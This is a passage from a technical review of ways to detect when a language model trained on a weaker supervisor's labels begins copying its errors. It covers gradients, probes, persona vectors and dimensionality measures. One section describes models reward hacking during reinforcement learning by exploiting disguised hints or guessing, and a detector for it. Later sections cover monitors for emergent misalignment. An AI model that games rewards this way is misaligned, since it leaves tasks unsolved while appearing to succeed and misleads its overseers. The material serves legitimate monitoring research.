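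| Stage | Summed push, 850 agreements | Summed push, 150 disagreements | Disagreements' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85 | 135 | 61% |
| Agreements reach 0.98 | 17 | 135 | 89% |
| Disagreements then reach 0.6 | 17 | 60 | 78% |

The disagreements' share rises to 89% before the student has adopted any of their labels, then falls as the student adopts them. A high share therefore means that these labels dominate training, not that the student is copying them. An observer who already tracks the student's probabilities also learns nothing new from the pushes, since each push is one minus a probability.

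The direction in which training pushes a token's logit does not determine whether the token's probability rises or falls. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01, and the supervisor gives them 0.39, 0.31 and 0.30. Training pushes the first token's logit down slightly, but its probability rises because the second token's logit falls much faster.

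### Examples that point the same way

Parameter gradients contain more information than pushes on logits. Liu and colleagues use a formula for neural networks in which each example's gradient is its push multiplied by the sensitivity of the logits to every parameter, so two examples with equal pushes can move the parameters in quite different directions.

Chatterjee (2020) argues in *Coherent Gradients* that networks learn shared patterns first because changes that help many examples add up, while changes that help only one example remain small. If m examples have gradients of length r, the sum of those gradients has length mr when they all point the same way, but r√m when they are all at right angles to one another.

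In the example, suppose that each gradient is as long as its push and that the gradients from agreements all point the same way. Once the agreements reach 0.98, the sum of their gradients has length 17. If the gradients from the 150 disagreements are unrelated to one another, as they would be for random errors, their sum has length 0.9 × √150, or about 11, and the agreements still have the larger effect. If the gradients from disagreements all point the same way, their sum has length 135. An average cosine of only 0.05 between pairs of them raises the length from 11 to 32. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that students copied errors on the longest prompts much sooner than they copied random errors.

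Chatterjee tested the idea on a small network that classified handwritten digits, after shuffling the labels of 25%, 50% or 75% of the training images. He split each step's reduction in loss between the correct and the shuffled labels. If G is the summed gradient of all examples and G_W that of the shuffled ones, their share is:

share = ⟨G, G_W⟩ / ⟨G, G⟩

With 25% and 50% shuffled, the correct labels at first accounted for most of the reduction, but after a few steps the shuffled labels overtook them and stayed ahead for most of the run. To check whether group size explained this, Chatterjee assigned images to the "correct" and "shuffled" groups at random, and one group no longer overtook the other. With 75% shuffled, the shuffled labels led from the start, though the network still eventually memorised them.

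An observer could calculate the same share for the disagreement subset. But difficult examples with correct labels can distort this measure, as they can the loss. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reports that a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the gradient once a network classifies the regular ones correctly. It also quotes an earlier, more extensive study that found a "complicated" connection between gradient alignment and generalization.

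Updates for other examples can also change a student's answer to an example that contributes no gradient itself. Zhong and colleagues found some evidence of this in the household tasks. When they stopped training the student to match the supervisor on successful actions the supervisor disfavoured, the Qwen student's final success rate rose from 80.7% to 87.8%. Adding a term that raised the probability of such an action whenever it fell below 0.5 brought the rate to 91.0%. The extra gain suggests that updates for other decisions had still been making these actions less likely, though the added term also trained the student on them directly.

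Measuring the cosine reliably takes many examples. Suppose the true mean gradients of two subsets are identical and have length 1, while individual gradients typically differ from the mean by a distance of 10. With 10 examples from each subset, the expected cosine is about 0.09, and with 1,000 it is about 0.91. As the student fits its labels, the mean gradient may shrink faster than the deviations, which would lower the measured cosine even if the true mean gradients still pointed the same way.

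### Gradient disparity

Before their work on susceptibility, Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, proposed comparing gradients from randomly chosen batches. Their starting point is a simple question: how much worse does the network do on batch 2 if it takes its next step on batch 1 instead? They derived an upper limit on this penalty that, under simplifying assumptions, grows with the distance between the two gradients. They call that distance *gradient disparity*:

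D(1, 2) = ‖g₁ − g₂‖

In practice, they average it over all pairs of five training batches, after rescaling the losses to compensate for gradients shrinking during training. Their main rule stops training once the average has risen in five epochs, not necessarily in a row.

On handwritten digits with 50% random labels, the rule stopped at a test error of 16.7%. The best possible stopping point gave 13.8%, and training to the end gave 25.7%. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the noisy data and validates on the rest, gave 17.9%. Stopping when the cosine between batches fell gave 35.7%, which is worse than not stopping early.

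Other comparisons of gradient disparity with cross-validation are less impressive than its claimed advantage on noisy data. In a second test on the digits, the two methods reached 97.32% and 97.28% accuracy, effectively a tie. On photographs in 100 classes, with only 1,280 training images, they reached 3.7% and 1.6%, where guessing would give 1%.

Disparity also rose in a network trained on digits with entirely correct labels. Test error stayed flat while test loss grew, which means the network was becoming overconfident in its mistakes. So disparity responds to overfitting in general, even without wrong labels. Forouzesh and Thiran tested image classifiers, not language models. They also warn that disparity alone may be insufficient with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter and is common in language-model training. In one of their runs with Adam, disparity began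 to fall after about 20 epochs while test loss kept rising.

A larger difficulty for weak-to-strong training is that two random batches contain the same kinds of supervisor error. Suppose the examples above come from a very large dataset with the same proportions, the agreements all share one gradient direction, and the disagreements share another at right angles to it. For batches of 100 and without rescaling, the typical disparity is 0.046 at the start and 0.045 after the agreements reach 0.98. It then falls to 0.020 as the student copies the supervisor's labels on the disagreements. Disparity seems best suited to errors that the student has to memorise one at a time, because those make batches differ.

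### Stopping when the gradient looks like noise

Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, ask instead whether the gradient still carries any information. Even a complete training set is only a sample of the possible examples, so its average gradient would rarely be exactly zero even if no further improvement were possible. Their *evidence-based criterion* stops training when the gradient is no larger than chance would produce:

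1 − (m/D) · Σₖ (gₖ² / vₖ) > 0

Here m is the number of examples in the batch, D the number of parameters, gₖ the batch gradient for parameter k, and vₖ the variance of that gradient across individual examples. Suppose there is one parameter, the variance is 4, and the batch has 100 examples. Chance alone would give a gradient of about 0.2. If the measured gradient is 0.6, the left side is 1 − 9 = −8, and training continues. If the gradient is 0.1, the left side is 0.75, and training stops.

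Tests of this criterion used small regression problems, a medical dataset, handwritten digits and a collection of company web pages. On the digits, a network with about 12 million parameters did at least as well with the criterion as with a validation set in all three runs that used small batches. When each step used all the training data, the criterion stopped training slightly too early, at a test loss of 0.12 instead of 0.09. The web page test is the closest to language, but it used simple classifiers on extracted features, not pretrained language models.

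None of those tests added wrong labels. Forouzesh and Thiran later included the criterion in their comparison on digits with 50% random labels, where it gave an error of 24.6%, hardly better than training to the end.

The criterion also assumes that the student passes a better point on its way to fitting the training data. On problems that Mahsereci and colleagues constructed so that no overfitting would occur, the criterion stopped training too soon. With a weak supervisor, it may instead stop too late, because it guards only against errors from finite sampling, and the supervisor's systematic errors would remain even with unlimited data. In the example with two directions, batches of 100 give a ratio m·g²/v of about 18 along the disagreement direction, however small the remaining gradient becomes. The criterion therefore never treats the gradient there as noise, so that direction always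 favours further training, and the student keeps copying the supervisor.

### Gradient fingerprints

GRIFT, short for Gradient Fingerprint, has been tried on language models, but for reward hacking rather than weak-to-strong training. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on tasks where they could earn the reward without solving the problem. The mathematics and coding prompts contained a disguised hint, and a set of logic questions was multiple-choice, so the model could guess. The model's written reasoning often looked plausible whether or not it had solved the problem, so GRIFT uses the gradient that this reasoning would produce if the model were trained on it.

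1. **Select layers.** For each layer of the model, compute how similar its internal activations are to those of the layer before. Keep the five layers with the lowest similarity, where the activations change most.
2. **Compute adapter gradients.** Attach adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, to those layers and freeze the rest of the model. For each response, compute the gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the adapters only.
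3. **Compress.** Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix to reduce it to 1,024 numbers, then scale the result to length one. Random projection roughly preserves which gradients are close to each other.
4. **Cluster.** Divide the resulting fingerprints into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
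5. **Inspect.** Have an expert examine the 16 responses nearest each centre, and treat the group with more genuine solutions as the non-hacking one. The team used a strong language model as the expert.

The score of any response then depends on its squared distance from the hacking centre, d⁻, and from the non-hacking centre, d⁺:

hacking score = e^(−d⁻) / (e^(−d⁺) + e^(−d⁻))

A response with d⁻ = 0.8 and d⁺ = 1.2, for example, scores 0.60.

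To check the results on mathematics and code, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and counted a response as hacking if the model then failed. For the logic questions, they had GPT-5 judge the reasoning. GRIFT reached an F1 of about 80% on both logic and code. TRACE, which tests how early in its reasoning a model can give the rewarded answer, reached about 60%. A language model that read the reasoning reached about 40% on logic and 10% on code.

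F1 is hard to interpret without knowing how common hacking is. If hacking is the class being scored, a detector that flags every response gets an F1 of 67% when half the responses are hacking and 89% when four-fifths are. On the coding task, hacking reached 81% by step 300. The make-up of the two groups, which the table gives for mathematics, is easier to interpret than F1.

| Training step | GRIFT's F1 | Genuine solutions in the "non-hacking" group | Genuine solutions in the "hacking" group |
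|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 80% | 36% |
| 10 | 76% | 82% | 34% |
| 15 | 67% | 75% | 23% |
| 20 | 16% | 47% | 4.5% |

GRIFT separated the two kinds of response from the earliest checkpoint, when TRACE reached at most 53%. By step 20, about 92% of responses were hacking and GRIFT failed, because k-means tends to split data into two groups of similar size. On the logic questions, a third group of fingerprints appeared by step 25, which also lowered GRIFT's score. GRIFT is therefore most useful while hacking is still spreading, when a warning would also help most.

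The inspection step was sometimes inaccurate. On code, the expert judged nearly all the inspected responses in the "non-hacking" group to be genuine, but only 55% to 59% of the whole group passed the test with a wrong hint. The labels were accurate enough to tell the hacking group from the non-hacking group, but not to estimate how much hacking there was.

The gradient's direction, rather than its size, seems to distinguish hacking responses from genuine ones. At step 5 on mathematics, the average norm was 0.23 for hacking responses and 0.24 for genuine ones, with standard deviations of about 0.1. GRIFT discards the norm when it scales each fingerprint to length one. On the logic questions at step 5, restricting GRIFT to five layers raised F1 from 73% to 83% and made the calculation 3.6 times faster.

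GRIFT would need adapting for weak-to-strong training. If every label is either "correct" or "incorrect", the two labels push the student in opposite directions, and the fingerprints would probably cluster by label. Tasks with worked solutions or long replies would suit the method better. Even then, the two groups might differ in subject or difficulty, and someone would have to recognise the supervisor's errors in the 32 inspected examples. An expert can notice a suspicious use of a hint without solving the problem, but a supervisor that is already the best available judge may have no comparable way to notice its own mistakes.

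### A peak in the gradient norm

The gradient norm takes much less work to obtain than any of these comparisons, since training software often records it anyway. Researchers are interested in it as a warning mainly because of work on *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model trained on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that the gradient norm peaked well before this change in behaviour. If that held generally, a developer could stop training at the peak or test the model more closely from then on.

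The peak has not been easy to reproduce. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model judge them. Turner and colleagues had earlier reported a clear spike in the gradient norm, but Rao and colleagues saw only one spike, at about step 200, and considered it spurious. Changes in the norm did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

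The norm also jumped at around steps 700 and 1,400, when the team switched the training data. A model that receives unfamiliar examples has a high loss and a large gradient, whatever those examples teach it. The norm was lower throughout the safe phase, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that the model needed weaker updates to learn safe advice. But the safe answers were originally much longer than the risky ones, and averaging the loss over more tokens can also reduce the norm.

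An early gradient peak may simply reflect learning of the narrow task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked task learning and emergent misalignment while models from four families learned to write insecure code over 40 steps. Models that became misaligned had, on average, completed 93% of their learning on the coding task by the time misalignment appeared. The last checkpoint before it appeared usually fell between steps 8 and 24. In such a run, a gradient peak during the first few steps would precede the misalignment even if the two were unrelated.

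The gradient norm isn't specific to copying because, under plain gradient descent, it contains the same information as the slope of the loss curve. As in the trial steps for susceptibility, a small step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖g‖ is the gradient norm. If η is 0.01 and the loss falls by 0.04 in one step, the norm must be about 2. The norm therefore peaks where the loss falls fastest. Adam and small batches make this relationship less exact, but they don't make the norm any more specific to copying.

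The gradient norm may not peak if the student learns the supervisor's errors gradually. In the two-component example from Oliveira and Paquette's setting, the training loss falls at a rate of 1.28 at the start and 0.003 at time 7, when the true error is lowest. The gradient norm drops by a factor of about 20 over that period and keeps dropping while the student copies the errors. It would peak only if the student learned the errors in a burst, for instance by discovering a simple rule that predicts many of them.

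With trusted labels, a gradient statistic could detect harmful learning specifically. If g is the gradient on the supervisor's weak labels and g_T the gradient on a trusted set, a small training step with learning rate η changes the trusted loss by about −η⟨g, g_T⟩. Training on the weak labels therefore improves the student on the trusted examples while the cosine between g and g_T is positive, and makes it worse once the cosine turns negative. In the two-component example, the sign changes exactly at the turn, at about time 7. But the sign only shows whether the trusted loss is falling or rising, and a developer with enough trusted labels to estimate g_T could measure that loss directly at each checkpoint.

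## Changes in internal representations

A gradient shows how the next training step will change a student, while the student's *activations* show the accumulated effect of many steps. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes from an input and passes to the next layer. In a language model, each layer typically produces several thousand activations for every token. A final linear step turns the last layer's activations into probabilities for the possible answers.

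Researchers often use a *linear probe* to find out what information activations contain. They freeze the model, run labelled examples through it, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a logistic regression:

probability that the label is 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Fitting the probe adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. If the probe predicts the labels of new examples well, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover those labels. Training a probe for the truth requires true labels, but measuring *representation drift*, the average change in activations on a fixed set of prompts since fine-tuning began, doesn't require any labels.

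A student could start copying without any change in its activations. Suppose a student judges whether answers are correct, and one activation, t, is +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones. Another, c, is +1 or −1 depending on a superficial cue that misleads the supervisor. If the student calls an answer correct whenever t + 0.5c is positive, it is always right. If training changes this score to t + 1.5c, the student follows the cue whenever the two conflict. A probe could still recover the truth perfectly because t is unchanged, and would fail only if training also removed t from the activations.

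### Probing a student trained on weak labels

Burns and colleagues tested this on some of their language datasets, using the activations just before the final step. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original model, trained on true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe trained on true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

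Both probes were trained on true labels, so the six-point difference must come from how fine-tuning changed the activations. Training on a supervisor's partly wrong labels made the truth easier to recover, closing 60% of the gap between the original model's probe and full fine-tuning on true labels.

The second probe was also noticeably more accurate than a student fine-tuned on weak labels. The student's answers come from a linear step applied to the same activations, so some of its errors come from that step rather than from its representations. Burns and colleagues compare this to a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) that models trained on biased labels gave biased answers but still represented the intended concept well.

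However, the experiment compares only the original model and the finished students, so the table would look the same if the probe's accuracy had reached 80% halfway through fine-tuning and then fallen to 78%. The experiment shows that a student can give wrong answers while representing the truth better than before, but it doesn't show what happens to the student's representations when copying starts to outweigh correction.

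Yao and colleagues tracked probe accuracy during pretraining. On two preference datasets, the accuracy of a last-layer probe and the accuracy of students trained on weak labels both rose sharply at first and then levelled off. They suggest that such measurements could help predict whether a student is likely to beat its supervisor. The similarity is partly to be expected, though, because the students were also linear classifiers on frozen activations and differed from the probes mainly in their labels.

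### When a probe finds something other than the truth

A more demanding test is to train a model to make systematic errors and then look for the right answers inside it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer questions wrongly whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly otherwise. When the models answered wrongly, linear probes could usually still find the right answer, especially in the middle layers.

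They scored the probes by AUROC, the same ranking measure EleutherAI used. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between prompts that led to truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The 75% figure is more relevant to weak supervision, where trusted labels may exist only for easy questions.

Training encouraged these models to keep track of the truth, because they still had to give correct answers when Bob was absent. Training a student only on weak labels does not encourage this on questions that the supervisor always gets wrong. The result shows that systematic errors need not erase a model's representation of the truth, but it may therefore overstate how well that representation survives ordinary weak-to-strong training.

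A probe may also compute an answer that the model never represented. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered correct results from models that had given wrong ones. But the activations also contain the numbers in the question, so the probe may have learned to do part of the calculation. Comparing probes on the same model before and after fine-tuning, as Burns and colleagues did, reduces this problem because both probes are equally able to learn the task.

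A probe may also detect something that often coincides with the truth, rather than the truth itself. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) discusses evidence that probes can pick up commonly held beliefs, or judgements of truth from another perspective. In weak-to-strong training, that perspective could be the supervisor's. If the supervisor is right on 95% of the trusted examples, a probe that perfectly recovers the supervisor's answer will score 95% on them. It could look like an excellent truth probe and still be wrong on every example where the supervisor errs.

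### What theory says about features unrelated to the task

Burns and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning on weak labels works by making knowledge the student already has easier to use. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem about two-layer networks. In their model, the true reward is a sum over several tasks:

r*(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

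Each task k depends on a single direction θₖ in the input space. The student has a separate group of neurons for each task. Pretraining has narrowed each direction to a subspace of s dimensions, far fewer than the input has, but hasn't identified the direction. The supervisor is a small network specialised in one task, the target.

The theorem shows that a constant share of the student's target neurons align almost exactly with the target direction. The number of steps needed grows roughly as s^(3/2) and doesn't depend on the full size of the input. The remaining alignment error ε cannot fall below a limit set partly by the supervisor's errors.

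Awano and Suzuki also bound the damage to other features. When training ends, the alignment of another task's neuron with its own direction has fallen by at most the following amount, apart from constant and logarithmic factors:

overlap + ε + χ/√s

The overlap is the squared length of that neuron's projection onto the target task's subspace before training. The factor χ is small when the other task has more neurons than the target or contributes less to the reward. Suppose the two tasks contribute equally, the target has 64 neurons, the other task has 512, and s is 128. Then χ is 0.125 and the last term is about 0.01. If the two tasks' directions have a cosine of 0.3, a neuron that points along the other task's direction has an overlap of at least 0.09, so similarity between tasks matters more than training noise.

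In a simulation with these sizes, the target neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 if they started with enough alignment and their activation functions met the theory's conditions. The other task's neurons stayed at almost 1.0. Under standard fine-tuning on the target task, however, those neurons turned towards the target direction and reached an alignment of about 0.8 with it.

In this contrast, the student's knowledge is protected by two choices in the weak-to-strong procedure, not by the weak labels themselves. The inputs come mostly from the target subspace, and a nonlinear function transforms the supervisor's outputs before training. Standard fine-tuning in the comparison uses inputs from all directions and untransformed labels. A developer who simply fine-tunes on weak labels may not make the same choices as the weak-to-strong procedure.

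The bound also covers only the first layer. Awano and Suzuki expect that training the output layer on the supervisor's labels would drive the weights on other tasks' neurons to zero, because the supervisor provides no information about those tasks. The student would then still represent the features but no longer use them. The theory does not predict when copying starts, because it includes errors on the target task only as a limit on how accurate the student can become.

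### Why drift alone is not evidence

If weak labels can improve a student's representation of the truth, large changes in its activations are not necessarily a bad sign. Fine-tuning also changes activations in ways that have little to do with the content of the training data. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base to express 24 traits, such as honesty or a desire for resources, and measured each copy's average shift in activations over 50 neutral prompts.

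One direction common to all the copies accounted for about half the length of each shift. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84, even when the traits were opposites. After the researchers removed the common direction, the shifts for opposite traits were no more opposed than random pairs of shifts. A student that corrects its supervisor and one that copies it might therefore drift in similar directions and by similar amounts.

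### Persona vectors and other trait directions

Drift is more informative when the observer knows what its direction represents. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025, in work with Anthropic, to monitor and predict changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait, such as malice, and when it does not. A shift in activations along this vector during fine-tuning should indicate that the model is acquiring the trait.

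Persona vectors seem stable enough that an observer can extract one before fine-tuning and keep using it afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the vectors form early in pretraining and that those from early checkpoints can still steer the model's behaviour after all its later training.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether such directions can reveal emergent misalignment, which researchers had also tried to detect from peaks in the gradient norm. They used seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The monitor works as follows:

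1. **Find the directions.** Before fine-tuning, give the model five instructions to show a trait and five to show its opposite, each with the same 30 questions. Subtract the average activations under one set of instructions from those under the other, and scale the result to length one.
2. **Measure the drift.** Every ten training steps, run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations. Record how far this average has moved along each of the seven directions.
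3. **Predict the behaviour.** Use earlier fine-tuning runs, in which a judge has already rated the model's answers, to fit a function from the seven numbers to the share of misaligned answers. Raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

The function was fitted on four datasets and tested on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. The true share of misaligned answers was above 6% at 217 of these checkpoints.

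| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one persona vector ("evil") | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Movement along the persona vector detected almost all dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The choice of directions mattered more than their number, since seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

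Nghiem and colleagues also trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or safe answers. In the Llama model, safe training produced 72% as much drift as dangerous training, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. Unlike the amount of drift, the trait directions could therefore distinguish harmful content from the general effects of fine-tuning.

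The alarm came before misalignment crossed the threshold in only four of 24 dangerous runs. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The activations mostly reflected what the model was already doing, so the monitor is mainly useful as an alternative to testing behaviour at every checkpoint, which takes more compute.

The monitor also depends heavily on suitable earlier runs. When the researchers left all the harmful-advice datasets out of the fitting, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they left out the extreme-sports data as well, it missed 68.0%. When they applied the function to a larger Qwen model without refitting, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

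To detect copying in the same way, a developer would need earlier runs with true labels that show when students copied their supervisors. Choosing the directions would also be harder. Honesty and power-seeking have no obvious connection to a supervisor's mistakes on science questions, and a developer cannot write instructions that elicit those mistakes without knowing what they have in common.

Researchers can extract the relevant direction from the supervisor itself in one setting, *subliminal learning*, where a student picks up a trait from a supervisor's outputs even though those outputs, such as sequences of numbers, seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared the shift in the student's activations with the direction associated with the trait in the supervisor. The similarity rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps, but stayed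 at about 0.1 in students trained on number sequences from a supervisor without the trait.

This comparison measures copying almost directly, because the control students show how much similarity ordinary fine-tuning produces. But the experimenters had given the supervisor the trait through its instructions, so they knew what to look for. A weak supervisor's errors may not correspond to any single direction.

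### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Another approach is to measure how the activations for different examples are arranged, which requires neither labels nor a known direction. *Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy around a given example. In D dimensions, doubling the radius around a point takes in about 2^D times as many neighbours, which is four times as many in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten. In high dimensions, most of a point's neighbours therefore lie at almost the same distance from it.

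Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, used this estimate:

LID = −1 / [(1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / r_max)], summed over the k nearest neighbours

Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and r_max is the largest of the k distances. LID is about 3.5 for four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and about 10.5 for four at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0. Ma and colleagues used 20 neighbours and the second-to-last layer, and averaged the result over ten batches of 128 training examples.

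In image classifiers trained on correct labels, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) fell during training and then levelled off. When 40% of the labels were randomly wrong, LID fell and then rose, while test accuracy rose and then fell.

Ma and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Training first gathers images of the same class into a low-dimensional region, then later moves each mislabelled image into the region of its wrong class. A photograph of a deer labelled "cat" differs from the cat images, so the cat region needs extra dimensions to include it.

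Their algorithm flags a turning point when LID is more than two standard deviations above its average over a window of preceding epochs. It then restores the network from the previous epoch and continues training on a blend of the given label and the network's own prediction. The weight on the given label is:

α = exp(−(i/T) · LIDᵢ / lowest earlier LID)

where i is the current epoch and T is the total number. Halfway through training, α is 0.61 if LID is at its earlier minimum and 0.47 if it is 50% higher. The blend resembles the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues later used for weak-to-strong training.

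The alarm may come late because the average includes epochs when LID was still falling. If the last five values were 5.2, 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 4.8, their average is 4.94 and their standard deviation 0.15. LID would have to rise from 4.8 to more than 5.24 before the algorithm reacted.

With 40% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training. On handwritten digits with 60% wrong labels, the figures were 94.7% and 45.5%. Computing LID added 1% to 2% to the training time. These results reflect both the trigger and the changed labels, so they do not show how well the trigger alone would choose a stopping point.

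*Less is More* (2025) tested a related estimate on language models. In one experiment, a BERT model learned to recognise seven emotions in dialogue. The average local dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first epoch, then rose to about 8 over the rest of training. The pattern was the same on training, validation and test data. Validation loss also rose strongly after the first epoch.

The model's F1 score, when weighted toward common emotions, began to fall after the second epoch, about one epoch after the local dimension reached its minimum. A score that counts all emotions equally kept improving until about the third epoch. The dimension therefore began to rise before the model got worse on common emotions, but while it was still getting better at rare ones.

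In a second task, keeping track of a user's requests, the local dimension was a better guide to accuracy than validation loss was. The loss reached its minimum after 7,500 batches and then rose, but accuracy continued to improve until roughly batch 25,000. The local dimension kept falling over the same period and levelled off at about the same time as accuracy.

Neither experiment added wrong labels or used a weak supervisor. A supervisor's systematic errors might not raise LID. If a supervisor mislabels all the long prompts, the student could move them together into their own region, where none would be an outlier. Ma and colleagues left the effect of less random label noise as an open question.

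### Reading the supervisor's activations

The supervisor's activations can also reveal which of its labels are likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used questions with known answers to train a small network that predicts whether a supervisor's answer is correct. The network's input is the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of the answer. It then gives each of the supervisor's answers to new questions a trust score between 0 and 1, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

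The network was trained on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and scored answers to five other such sets. It ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 92% of the time, and 98% of the labels it selected were correct. On difficult competition mathematics, these figures were 83% and 69%. The table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples.

| Task and models | Before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | True labels |
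|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B supervising 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B supervising 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B supervising 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B supervising 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Filtering helped in all four cases and often did about as well as true labels, but only partly because it removed errors. In the last case, the student scored higher than one trained on true labels, although almost 5% of its labels disagreed with the official solutions. Replacing those labels with the official ones lowered its accuracy slightly, to 43.6%. Many of the moves that differed from the official solutions were good alternatives, and most of the advantage over ordinary training on true labels came from the choice of puzzles.

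Trust functions act before training and do not detect copying, but they could support a monitor because the labels with the lowest trust scores give an estimate of the supervisor-wrong subset. A student that began to agree with those labels on new questions would probably be copying errors. Agreement on the disagreement subset is weaker evidence of copying, since many of its labels correct the student's mistakes. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test this use.

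The method needs labelled questions of a similar kind, and the scores became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs access to the supervisor's activations, so it can't be used with a human supervisor.

### Following two probes through training

An experiment could separate copying from other internal changes by training two probes at every checkpoint, one to predict the true answer and the other to predict the supervisor's. On ordinary data the two probes would be hard to tell apart, because their labels mostly agree. Researchers would therefore choose examples so that the supervisor is right on half of them. On a balanced two-answer task, the supervisor's answer would then give no information about the true one, and a probe trained to predict one but tracking the other would score only 50%.

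If the student's answers show increasing copying, the probes could distinguish three cases:

| Probe for the truth | Probe for the supervisor's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Only the final step has changed |
| Steady | Improves | The student has learned to predict the supervisor's errors but still represents the truth |
| Gets worse | Improves | The supervisor's errors are displacing the student's knowledge of the task |

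Retraining the final step on a few trusted labels might restore the correct answers in the first two cases, but probably not in the third. Running the same probes on a student trained on true labels would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning in general.

The experiment would need many true labels. The supervisor in Shi and colleagues' SciQ experiment made 162 errors per 1,000 questions, so 1,000 questions would yield a balanced set of only 324. Even if all 324 were used for testing, a probe with 75% accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is too large to measure small changes between checkpoints. Training the probes would require more examples.

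No published study appears to have followed both probes through weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues probed only for the truth, before and after fine-tuning. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* used probes for both the model's answer and the correct one, but the errors were the model's own, not a supervisor's. *Reason to Rote* tested whether the correct answer was still detectable at each layer on examples whose wrong labels models had memorised. That is the closest match to copying, but the test was done after the models had memorised the errors, so it could not show how their representations changed during memorisation.

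## Measuring how early and how reliably a signal warns

Over a finished run, any two quantities that rise steadily correlate, so even the step number would correlate with copying. Such a correlation is weak evidence that a signal can give a warning. A developer needs an alarm that goes off before a decline and stays silent in runs without one.

### Testing a signal as a predictor

A fair test has four parts:

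1. Use true labels to define the *onset* in each run, meaning the step at which the unwanted change begins. For a student that copies its supervisor, this could be the turn.
2. Hide those labels from the detector, along with everything that happens later in the run.
3. Choose the alarm threshold on one set of runs and test it on others.
4. Report the *lead time* (the number of steps from alarm to onset), the share of onsets missed, and the share of runs without an onset that raised an alarm anyway.

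The last three numbers need to appear together, because a detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every run never misses an onset and has the longest possible lead time. A good baseline is an alarm raised at the same step in every run, with the step chosen from the onsets in earlier runs. A signal that cannot beat this baseline provides no useful information about the run in progress. Any waiting period before an alarm also shortens the lead time, as the patience setting does in Label Wave.

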